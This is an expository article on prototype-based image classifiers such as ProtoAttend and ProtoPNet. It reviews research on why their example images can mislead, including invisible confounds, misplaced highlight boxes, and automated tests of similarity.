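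A common measure of how far the images of a class have drawn together is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac1C\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within classes, $\Sigma_B$ describes the variation between class means, and $\dagger$ marks a kind of matrix inverse. A value of zero means that every training image of a class has exactly the same encoding.

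This is harmless for a classifier that only has to produce labels, and Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness improved as it happened. But it can be a problem when a model has to choose one sandal from about 3,300. If all the sandals had the same encoding, they would have the same key and the same score, and sparsemax would divide the weight equally among them. To put all the weight on one, training has to enlarge the small differences that remain until the leading candidate's score is a full point ahead. If two keys of 16 numbers differ by 0.01 in one position, the query would need a value of 400 in that position to create such a gap. The differences that decide which sandal appears on the screen might therefore be ones the network had almost erased because they didn't help with the label.

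This inference depends on several things being true at once. Papyan and colleagues used ordinary classifiers and did not crop or flip their training images to vary them, whereas Arık and Pfister did. The penalty for spreading the weight also works against collapse, because keeping keys apart lowers it. And real networks don't collapse completely. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that measures of collapse in published experiments typically level off above zero, at a point that depends on the dataset, the network and the training settings. One reason they give is that the last layers can't freely rearrange what the earlier layers pass on. Some variation from the earlier layers therefore survives, and the question is what it consists of.

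The closest thing to a direct test is in Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on only the merged labels. The network's encodings collapsed into five clusters, as expected. They then used an automatic method to split each cluster in two and trained a simple classifier on the encodings, using the halves as labels. The classifier assigned over 93 per cent of the test images to the correct original class, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The separation between the halves remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

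In that network, the small differences left after collapse still distinguished an aeroplane from a dog, which counts against the idea that they must be meaningless. But two sandals have far more in common than an aeroplane and a dog, and the result weakens as the images become more alike. When Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-100's official groups of similar things, the network kept buses apart from bicycles but mixed bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. They saw no finer structure in one of the three network designs they tried. They also didn't test whether the remaining differences between two photographs of the same kind of thing concern the thing itself or how it was photographed, which is the question that matters for prototypes.

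### Features that people cannot see

There is good evidence that networks can label images correctly using features that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of an image that was enough for a confident decision. For CIFAR-10, their procedure repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal reduces the network's confidence least. The last pixels left are the ones that best support the network's decision by themselves.

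One network labelled CIFAR-10 images with 92.48 per cent accuracy from only 5 per cent of their pixels, or about 51 out of 1,024, compared with 92.52 per cent from whole images. It was on average slightly more confident about the reduced images, which look like scattered dots to people. People classify about 94 per cent of the full images correctly, but four participants who tried to classify 100 of the reduced ones were right only 19.2 per cent of the time on average, when guessing would give 10 per cent.

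On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network needed about 9 per cent of an image's pixels on average to reach 90 per cent confidence. Many of these pixels lay along the image's borders, although the object is often near the centre. They traced the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and were patches of sky in one of a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. They distinguish it from overfitting because overfitting lowers test accuracy, whereas the patterns they found also hold in the test images. New networks trained only on the 5 per cent remnants did nearly as well on the remnants of test images as ordinary networks do on whole ones. When the 5 per cent of pixels were chosen at random, accuracy was only about 50 per cent. Overinterpretation is closer than overfitting to what Arık and Pfister describe, since the features are real regularities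 of the dataset that people don't recognise.

A few pixels may be enough for a decision, but the network may not rely on them when it sees the whole image. The procedure also keeps the pixels that best support the class the network had already predicted, so the choice of pixels may reveal that class. The remnants were specific to the network that produced them. One network labelled its own remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy, while a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, labelled them with 25.8 per cent accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data allow many different rules that work equally well. If so, two prototype models of the same design, trained on the same data, could reach the same label through different features and show different examples.

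An accurate explanation of a model that relies on incidental features should look strange. Carter and colleagues warn that methods which steer explanations towards what people expect can hide the problem. By the same reasoning, a single prototype that looks irrelevant may accurately reflect the encoder's reliance on such features.

Newer encoders than those in that study also pick up signals that people can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 of them, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They found that an image's encoding often reveals how the picture was taken or processed. With 95 per cent of each image masked, so that hardly any of the subject was left, a simple classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer from CLIP-type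 encodings more than 20 per cent of the time, and for some encoders more than 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

For prototypes, it matters more that these traces affect which images count as neighbours. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph and had it find the matching one from the other type of camera. One encoder was almost perfect when all the wrong answers also came from the other type of camera. When the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, its success rate fell below 85 per cent. In the failures, the nearest image showed a different object or scene but came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

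Ramos and colleagues found a similar effect on labels when they changed only how the images were compressed, which leaves traces people can't see, and classified each image by its nearest training images. The effect was large in some encoders, but only when compression was correlated with class. When they assigned the compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly below normal. Encoders trained on images alone were the least affected.

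Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, then showed that such coincidences in the training data are a cause of the sensitivity. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and varied how often a class's images received its assigned setting. The stronger the link, the more information about compression the trained network's encodings contained, and the more compression interfered with its labels. The encodings also contained more information about resizing and the make of camera, which the experiment had not tied to any class.

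When the link between class and compression was strong, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images but rose on test images that carried the same link. A developer whose test data came from the same source as the training data would have seen an improvement.

Natural collections contain weaker links of the same kind. In a large set of captioned photographs from the web, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They argue that encoders tend to learn these traces because they are simpler than the concepts people use. Varying the colour and sharpness of the training images made the encoders much less sensitive to the traces.

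None of these encoders was part of a prototype model, but a prototype model that uses one of them compares images in the same space. This can happen without sparsity, though sparsity could change how the result looks to a viewer. If ten prototypes match partly by camera and all show different dogs, the dogs are at least a clue to what the prototypes have in common, but a viewer who sees only one prototype can't make that comparison.

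### Six other reasons for a poor prototype

Arık and Pfister have an appendix on why prototypes may be poor in general. It lists six causes, and high sparsity isn't one of them:

1. The candidates include nothing closely related to the input.
2. People and encoders differ in which features they use to tell classes apart.
3. The members of a class vary so much that training is difficult.
4. The encoder doesn't represent the input accurately.
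5. The comparison of queries and keys isn't good enough to produce suitable weights.
6. The final layer isn't separate enough from the encoder and the attention.

They think the first three may be inherent to the problem, while better models and losses could reduce the rest. Only the second resembles the explanation in the footnote. Any of the others could produce an example that looks wrong even if incidental features played no part. For example, if the database contains no leopard in the right pose, even a perfect encoder can't show one.

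Their own results include poor prototypes even without the extra penalty. When they used sparsemax alone to detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, they found the prototypes less interpretable on average than on other datasets. They suspect that the task is hard to judge by eye and that the encoder was not good enough, which its lower accuracy also suggests. A lack of related examples may have contributed too, since the database held 4,096 images, compared with 32,768 for CIFAR-10.

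A very sparse model can also choose good prototypes. With sparsemax and the penalty together, the prototypes for a Fashion-MNIST sandal shared its long heel and straps. In a collection of fruit photographs, the model often picked the same fruit from a very similar angle. A single example can be enough when the candidates include a near-duplicate of the input. However, Arık and Pfister selected these pictures for publication, so the pictures don't show how often a very sparse model chooses well.

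## What inspecting the prototypes reveals and what it misses

Arık and Pfister noticed that the leopard's prototype was unsatisfying by looking at it. Looking is the cheapest check on a prototype model, and a careful inspection has five steps:

1. List the prototypes with the largest weights and note how much of the total weight they carry.
2. Check whether their labels match the label that the model predicted.
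3. Set each prototype beside the input and name the feature that the two seem to share.
4. Search the other candidates for images that resemble the input more closely.
5. Look at other inputs that match the same prototype, and see whether they have that feature too.

The first two steps need only a list of weights and labels. The third produces a guess about what the model matched, and the last tests that guess.

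It is easiest to guess what a model matched on when the inputs are words. Arık and Pfister also trained ProtoAttend to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types, such as "animal" and "educational institution". For an entry about a high school in Hazen, Arkansas, the model gave weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.13 to entries about high schools in Baltimore, Chile and Iran. These schools are in three different countries, so location probably had little to do with the match, and the obvious thing they share is being high schools. If the model had put all its weight on the Baltimore school, a reader could not have ruled out that it was matching American place names.

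### ProtoAttend's animals and skin lesions

The leopard comes from a set of animal photographs that Arık and Pfister used to compare ProtoAttend's examples with another method's. They were pleased with the prototypes for a chimpanzee, a zebra, a dalmatian and a tiger. They were less satisfied with those for a bat, an otter and a wolf, because other images in the collection looked more like the inputs. The model labelled all these photographs correctly and every prototype came from the right class, so checking the labels would have found nothing wrong with any of them, including the leopard.

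They didn't test whether the leopard match depended on the coat pattern. They counted the chimpanzee's background and the grass under the dalmatian among the most prominent similarities in the successful cases. A shared background makes a prototype look more like the input, so it can make a match seem better to a viewer even if the match depends on an incidental feature.

The penalty for spreading the weight was very weak in this model, with a coefficient of 0.000001, an eightieth of the one for CIFAR-10. Sparsemax was therefore probably the main reason the leopard ended up with a single prototype.

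Arık and Pfister found the melanoma prototypes harder to interpret than the rest, but these prototypes sometimes shared features with the input that help doctors recognise the disease, such as a non-circular shape or an irregularly notched border. The photographs came from several clinical centres, each with a variety of devices. If the model matched two photographs because of the device, a viewer would have trouble noticing, since encoders can pick up traces of the camera that people can't see.

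Inspection was more informative when the model made mistakes. For some misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the prototypes came from the wrong class and looked like the input, which suggested what had confused the model. A developer can respond by adding training images of the two classes or by changing the loss.

Arık and Pfister also turned the label check into a confidence score, the share of the weight on prototypes of the predicted class. Predictions with high scores were right much more often. On handwritten digits, the model reached an error rate of 0.21 per cent by leaving 0.45 per cent of the images unlabelled. But the score is less useful with few prototypes. A decision that rests on one prototype can only score 0 or 1, and the leopard, whose single prototype had the right label, would have scored 1.

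### Finding and removing confounded prototypes

ProtoAttend picks new prototypes for every input, so inspecting one decision reveals little about the next. ProtoPNet and similar models use the same prototypes for every input, so a person who checks them once has checked the examples behind every decision.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a procedure based on inspecting prototypes. For each prototype, the program retrieves the five or ten training images that match it best and highlights the matching area in each. If that area looks like a confound, the user rejects it, and the program adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The network then trains further, with an extra penalty on prototypes that respond to anything on the list. The cycle repeats until the user finds nothing more to reject.

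The first test of this method used five bird species, with a coloured square added to the training images of three of them, in a different colour for each species. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned to recognise the squares and did much worse on test images, which had none. With one example of each square on the forbidden list, the network did as well as one trained on images without squares. A rival method that relies on human-drawn outlines of the birds did not reach that level even with outlines for every training image.

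In a test with natural confounds, Bontempelli and colleagues moved birds onto the backgrounds of other species. They corrected the prototypes of the five species for which a network trained on whole photographs fell furthest behind one trained on the birds alone. In the first round, prototypes for two of the species showed branches, and one for a third showed sky. Rejecting them exposed new confounds, such as a chain that replaced the branches for one species. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted all the prototypes. The average F1 score for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' strongest response that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88.

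A single inspection would have missed the chain, because the network started using it only after losing the branches. Bontempelli and colleagues also noticed that, on confounded data, replacing each prototype with the nearest training patch tended to move the prototypes closer to the confounds. They switched this step off for their experiments.

A later version of the paper adds an online experiment in which laypeople gave the feedback. It reports that the feedback was simple to give and helped the network learn prototypes without confounds.

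### The Proto-RSet study

ProtoPDebug has to train the network again after each round. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this by leaving the encoder and the prototypes as they are and changing only the weights in the last layer. Their system, Proto-RSet, calculates in advance which weights would work nearly as well as the best ones. If $w^*$ is the best list of weights, $\ell(w^*)$ its loss on the training data and $\theta$ the highest acceptable loss, these are approximately the lists $w$ for which

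$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\le\theta-\ell(w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from $w^*$. To remove a prototype, the program looks for a list in this set that gives it a weight of zero, which takes at most a few seconds. If there is no such list, the program warns the user.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the system on a model with planted confounds. They added a coloured square to every training image of 100 of the 200 bird species, in a slightly different colour for each species. Each square was a fifth of the image's width and height and was placed at random. The validation and test images had no squares. From the ProtoPNets they trained, they chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, and checked by eye that it had learned the squares. They judged 27 of its 1,509 prototypes to be clearly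 confounded. For each of these, the highlighted box and the three most similar training patches lay entirely on squares.

They then recruited people through the website Prolific and asked them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers rejected 20 for either finding no more than two of the 27 or removing more than two prototypes that came from images without squares. The other 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes to produce a corrected model. Donnelly and colleagues also gave each person's list of removals to other methods. The table shows averages, with standard deviations for accuracy.

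| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Pushing the weights towards zero and retraining the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

ProtoPDebug has the best average, but its results varied widely, and some of its models were much less accurate than the original.

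The study shows that people without training can find a confound when it is large and brightly coloured and they know what to look for. But about two in five of those who finished did not meet a fairly low standard, and only four people earned the bonus for correcting every error within half an hour. When Donnelly and colleagues looked more closely at the results of one user who had found all 27 prototypes, they saw that seven prototypes whose boxes lay mostly on a square were still in the model.

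Removing the prototypes did not make the model more accurate on birds without squares, probably because a prototype that responds to squares hardly affects how the model classifies an image that has none. The squares may have caused the encoder to learn less about the birds during training, and Proto-RSet doesn't change the encoder.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Nobody plants the confounds in medical images, and a person inspecting the images doesn't know in advance what to look for. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) survey prototype models in medical imaging in *Deep Prototype Learning*. They list text markers on X-rays, the edges of images and coloured artefacts on skin among the features that prototypes pick up instead of signs of disease. They consider such shortcuts a primary reason models trained at one hospital often do badly at another.

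Bontempelli and colleagues trained a model to tell chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from those of people without any disease. They used 250 positive and 7,390 negative images for training, and tested the model on images from two other collections. An ordinary ProtoPNet labelled too many people as positive, and its F1 score was 0.26. After three rounds of corrections with ProtoPDebug, the score rose to 0.54. The corrections covered only obvious confounds, such as prototypes on the arms and elbows or outside the outline of the body. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a medical expert could also specify which parts of the lungs matter.

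It can be hard to tell whether a strange prototype is a mistake. Donnelly and colleagues inspected a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The tenth seemed confounded, but according to Proto-RSet, every comparably good set of weights used it. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

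Donnelly and colleagues treat this as a case where the data contradict the user's request, and they count the warning as an advantage of their system. But removing a shortcut that the model relies on heavily will also lower test accuracy if the test images contain the same shortcut. The fall to 57.9 per cent therefore shows how much the model relied on the prototype, but it doesn't show whether the prototype was medically sound.

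Le and colleagues examined 101 papers closely, and 26 of them describe models that explain decisions using parts of images or using cases. Only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

### Artefacts that people can't see

People can see text markers and coloured squares. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested a confound that is much harder to see. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training images of those species as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality. JPEG compression discards detail to make files smaller, and leaves artefacts that they describe as almost unrecognisable to people. A real dataset could have the same kind of confound if its images came from different sources.

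They trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different encoder. They then compressed test images of the compressed species in the same way and kept those that the network labelled correctly. For each image, they recorded the score of the best-matching prototype, then measured it again on the uncompressed version. The scores fell sharply, although the two versions look alike to a person.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the 75 highest scores before and after compression for one image per network, to see whether the scores had fallen in proportion, which would have left the explanation unchanged. The top few prototypes for the compressed version were generally not the top ones for the original, and vice versa. A viewer would have seen different examples depending on how someone had saved the file.

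The networks' accuracy also depended on the artefacts. In the table, the "matching" test images have the same species compressed as in the altered training data, and the "original" ones have no added compression. The last two columns show results for a countermeasure that gave every training image a 50 per cent chance of compression.

| Encoder | Ordinary training, original images (%) | Half the species compressed, matching images (%) | Half the species compressed, original images (%) | Random compression, matching images (%) | Random compression, original images (%) |
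|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 74.70 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 76.58 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 74.59 | 76.30 |

When the test images were compressed in the same way as the training images, the networks did better than after ordinary training, presumably because the compression artefacts narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100. On the original test images, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 percentage points. The two test sets differ only in the 100 species whose training images had been compressed, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

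Someone inspecting these networks on compressed images would have seen a bird's head paired with the head of a similar bird, with a high score. Neither this pairing nor the good accuracy on matching images would have given any sign that the networks relied on compression. Hoffmann and colleagues found this reliance by changing the input in a way that should not have mattered.

Random compression brought the two accuracies to within two points of each other and made the scores much less erratic, though not completely stable. But a developer has to suspect compression before thinking of this remedy. The experiment is also an extreme case, because the artefacts appeared in every image of the compressed species and in no others.

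In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise designed to distort the network's explanation, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, it matched the same prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach, but still labelled the image correctly. They tried this on 200 correctly labelled images and moved the match for at least one of the top five prototypes in 99.5 per cent of them with one encoder and 93.0 per cent with another.

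Training the networks on images with similar noise lowered these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent. Such noise is unlikely to occur by accident, so the experiment is better evidence of how much a network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgement than of how often it does.

### The highlighted box may be in the wrong place

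To name the shared feature, a viewer looks inside the box that ProtoPNet draws around the matching patch. ProtoPNet makes this box by enlarging its grid of similarity scores, as if each cell depended only on the part of the photograph directly beneath it. But every layer of a deep network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so a cell in the last layer may depend on the entire image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the area each cell depends on but never uses it.

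They compared the standard method with two others that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels that influenced it. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages its results over several noisy copies of the image. The other, Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), uses a set of rules to divide the score among the pixels. To find out which method picks the right pixels, they masked those that each method ranked highest, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how much of the score was left:

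$$\tau(a)=\frac{\tilde s(a)}{s}$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\tilde s(a)$ is the score after masking a share $a$ of the image. A ratio near 1 means that the masked pixels had little influence. In one example, masking the standard method's pixels made almost no difference, while masking 1 per cent of the image according to SmoothGrad reduced the score to 2 per cent of its original value. PRP achieved the same with half a per cent.

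In the decision tree ProtoTree, the areas that the standard method highlighted in bird prototypes had hardly any influence on the score. When Xu-Darme and colleagues masked those areas, the score stayed at about 98% of its original value, averaged over all the masking levels.

They then used outlines of the birds to count the patches that seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5 per cent of the highlighted pixels lay on the bird. Each cell gives the share of prototypes, then the share of patches in test images.

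| Model | Encoder | Standard method (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | PRP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 51.9 | 8.7 / 14.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 15.4 / 23.3 | 11.4 / 19.9 | 10.0 / 16.6 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 2.0 / 8.8 | 1.0 / 6.1 | 1.3 / 8.0 |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes appear to be pieces of background with the standard method, but only one does with PRP. The differences are smaller for ProtoPNet, which used photographs cropped to the bird, so even a misplaced box is likely to land on the bird. With PRP, a tenth of the prototypes in the VGG-19 version still appear to be background, so the standard method is not always wrong when it shows a prototype as background.

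In one example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, a match seems to compare tree branches, but the network was also using the bird. ProtoPDebug's users rejected branch prototypes based on similar pictures, and some of those prototypes may also have responded partly to the bird. But the ProtoPDebug study had independent evidence that the network relied on the background, because its species were chosen for how badly changing the background affected their classification.

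A misplaced box can also hide a real confound. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite work by Gautam and colleagues in which ProtoPNet's pictures concealed a network's reliance on an artefact such as a watermark. They also warn that even when the box is correctly placed on the bird, the network may be using features that people can't make sense of. ProtoAttend compares whole images, so it has no boxes to misplace, but it also doesn't show viewers what matched.

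### How much a strange or plausible prototype counts for

A strange prototype is stronger evidence of a confound than a plausible one is of soundness. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 100 prototypes and 20 are confounded, ten by visible features such as branches and ten by invisible ones such as compression artefacts. An inspector spots nine of the visible confounds and also objects to four of the 80 sound prototypes. A prototype the inspector objects to then has a 69% chance of being confounded, up from 20% before inspection, while one that passes still has a 13% chance.

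| | Look strange | Look plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 9 | 11 |
| Sound | 4 | 76 |
| Share confounded | 69% | 13% |

Before inspection, each prototype has a 20 per cent chance of being confounded. If it looks strange, that chance rises to 69 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate. The chance falls only to 13 per cent if the prototype looks plausible, and more than half of the confounded prototypes pass inspection because they look plausible.

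The warning is only useful if the display is accurate. If misplaced boxes made 28 of the 80 sound prototypes look like background, about the rate that Xu-Darme and colleagues found for ProtoTree, only 9 of the 37 strange-looking prototypes would be confounded, or 24 per cent, barely more than before the inspection. A better display would fix this, but it would not help with invisible confounds. If all 20 confounds were invisible and the inspector still objected to four sound prototypes, 20 of the 96 that passed would be confounded, or 21 per cent, so the inspector's approval would be no evidence that a prototype was sound.

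## Tests of whether the chosen examples are meaningfully similar

People can't find an invisible confound by looking at prototypes, so several research groups have replaced human judgement with automated measurements. They check the prototypes against labels that the network never saw, or they change the input and measure how its match to the prototype changes.

### Matching the finer kind

The easiest test is to count how often the example has the label that the model predicted. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, call this the identical class test. Failing it is serious, because few people would accept a photograph of a dog as the reason for the label "cat". But ProtoAttend's training already favours prototypes of the right class, so a pass is little evidence of meaningful similarity, and the leopard's prototype would have passed. *From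 Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a framework for scoring prototype explanations, nevertheless measures correctness by this kind of label agreement.

The identical subclass test is harder because it uses a distinction that the training labels left out. Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to two new classes, A and B, and trained networks to tell A from B. If frogs and ships both ended up in A, the network never had to tell them apart. For each test image that the network labelled correctly, the researchers retrieved the most similar training image and counted how often the two came from the same original class. If A and B contain five original classes each, picking a training image at random from the correct new class would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

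This test comes closest to addressing the complaint about the leopard. ProtoAttend's training rewards choosing examples with the same label as the input, so the test checks whether they share anything more. Nobody has labelled the leopards by pose or coat, so we can't count how often the chosen examples match on those features. The test instead hides an existing label from the model during training, then counts how often the chosen examples share it with the input.

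Hanawa and colleagues applied the tests to ordinary networks rather than prototype models, using similar examples looked up after training. They measured similarity using raw inputs, the last hidden layer, all hidden layers together, and loss gradients, which describe how each example would change the network in training. For each, they tried several ways of comparing two lists of numbers. Cosine similarity depends only on the lists' directions as vectors, while the dot product, which ProtoAttend uses, also depends on their magnitudes. The table shows success rates in per cent. The averages cover image, text and tabular data, and those for hidden layers leave out the simplest models, which have none. The last two columns are for MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study.

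| What the measure compares | Class test, average | Subclass test, average | Class test, CIFAR-10 | Subclass test, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | 66.9 | 62.1 | 30 | 29 |
| Last layer, distance | 88.0 | 63.1 | 100 | 29 |
| Last layer, cosine | 88.8 | 63.6 | 100 | 32 |
| Last layer, dot product | 57.9 | 28.4 | 100 | 22 |
| All layers, cosine | 87.1 | 73.8 | 97 | 71 |
| Loss gradients, dot product | 70.1 | 40.3 | 26 | 20 |
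| Loss gradients, cosine | 99.6 | 75.3 | 99 | 54 |

On CIFAR-10, the last layer scores perfectly on the class test but little better than a comparison of pixels on the subclass test. The two columns come from separately trained networks because the class test uses the original labels and the subclass test uses merged ones. The networks for the subclass test labelled 92 per cent of images correctly, yet about seven in ten of the examples that the last layer retrieved for correct decisions came from the wrong subclass. ProtoAttend also computes its queries and keys from the encoder's output, so the last-layer rows are the most relevant to it.

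The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, whose network separated aeroplanes from dogs after training on merged labels, but both results could hold. A classifier can use one small, consistent difference between two groups, whereas the nearest neighbour depends on all the differences. The last layer may therefore still contain the distinction between frogs and ships, even if that distinction doesn't determine which image is closest. The two studies also merged different numbers of classes. Hanawa and colleagues had pre-trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the full training set, and they don't say with which labels. If they used the original ten, the networks had already learned to distinguish frogs from ships, though this later had little effect on which images were closest in the last layer.

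The dot product does badly because a training example whose key contains large numbers can score highly against almost any input. In the frog example, the query was (1, 1, 0, 0), and candidate A matched it exactly and scored 1.0. A candidate with the key (4, 0, 9, 9) points in a very different direction but scores 4/2 = 2.0, so sparsemax would give it all the weight. In the study, a few such examples repeatedly came up as the explanation for unrelated images. ProtoAttend trains its keys to be compared by dot product, so the problem may be smaller there, but a developer could easily check whether the same few prototypes keep appearing.

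The cosine of loss gradients has the best averages, partly because it uses the training example's label. In a model with a single layer, it splits into two factors:

$$\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are the errors in their predicted probabilities. The first factor is never negative when the labels agree but can be negative when they differ, which makes the class test easy to pass. On the subclass test, the first factor alone did about as well as chance.

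A network that matched images by camera or compression would score at about chance on the subclass test if these features were unrelated to the subclass. The test would miss an incidental feature that correlates with the subclass. For example, a network that matched frogs by the green leaves behind them would retrieve other frogs and pass. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge, a network that does not distinguish the subclasses will fail with any measure of similarity. In that case, the odd example accurately shows what the network does. They plotted the networks' encodings to check that the networks did distinguish the subclasses, but found only vague clusters for CIFAR-10.

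Their third test, taken from earlier work on heat maps, checks faithfulness. They ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with a trained network and once with the same network before training, when its weights are random. If the two rankings agree, the explanation has little to do with what the network learned. Comparing raw inputs fails because it gives identical rankings. The last layer passed, with correlations between the rankings of 0.04 to 0.24 on images, although they were about 0.6 on one tabular dataset. The cosine of all layers, which did well on the subclass test, failed on handwritten digits with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.02 with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. A confounded prototype would pass this test easily, because a network has to learn to rely on compression artefacts.

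### Changing one property of the image

Matching labels don't show which feature two images share. To identify it, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, shifted an image's hue, reduced its contrast or saturation, warped its shapes with a wave, or smoothed away its texture. They then measured how far the similarity score for a ProtoPNet prototype fell. They adjusted the strength of each change so that all five moved the encodings by the same distance on average, because otherwise hue might look important only because they had changed it more.

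For one photograph, the importance of a property is the original score $g$ minus the score after the change, $\hat g$, at the same place in the image. To describe a prototype in general, they average this difference over all training images $k$ and give more weight to those that match the prototype well:

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\,g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

One of their prototypes shows a bird's webbed feet, and a viewer would probably assume the webbing matters. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

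| Photograph | Original score | After hue shift | After warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 (no feet visible) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hue gets (1.5 × 4.0 + 1.0 × 3.0 + 0) / 7.5 = 1.2, and shape gets (0.1 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 + 0) / 7.5 = 0.13. A plain average would give hue 0.83, because it would count the third photograph, which had nothing to match, as much as the others. In the real case, hue also dominated and shape mattered little. Nauta and colleagues then found that birds of other species that strongly matched the prototype had red feet without webbing. Another prototype, which seemed to show a red eye, had a low hue score and also matched black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

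The method can therefore correct a viewer's guess about a prototype that looks sensible. It doesn't show whether the feature is a good reason for the classification. The same hue score could come from red feet, which may be a fair way to recognise a species, or from the colour of the water. The method also tests only the properties that someone thought to alter. The JPEG experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues was in effect such a test, with compression as the altered property.

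To show that the scores are reliable, Nauta and colleagues recalculated them on the test images and report no significant difference from the training images. But the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally mean that the scores do differ, though perhaps by very little.

A developer could apply the method to ProtoAttend with little change by altering the leopard photograph and checking whether the same prototype still ranked first. If warping the spots did not change the top prototype but recolouring the background did, the coat pattern would be a poor explanation of the match.

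### Changing everything outside the box

ProtoPNet's box is meant to show which part of an image produced the match with a prototype. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they take the best-matching prototype and draw the box around the top 10 per cent of its similarity values. A program then makes 40 small changes to only the pixels outside the box, each designed to lower the similarity. If the box were accurate, the similarity would stay the same.

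The table shows how far the box moved (100 per cent would mean no overlap with its old position), how much the similarity fell, and how accuracy changed. TesNet and ProtoPool are later models related to ProtoPNet.

| Model | Box moved (%) | Similarity fell (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
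| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

In ProtoPNet, about 13 prototypes of other species on average also came to match better than the one that had matched best. For the last row, Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on images with random patches covered and penalized it if a prototype's response changed when the rest of the image was hidden. This removed most of the effect without lowering accuracy on normal photographs.

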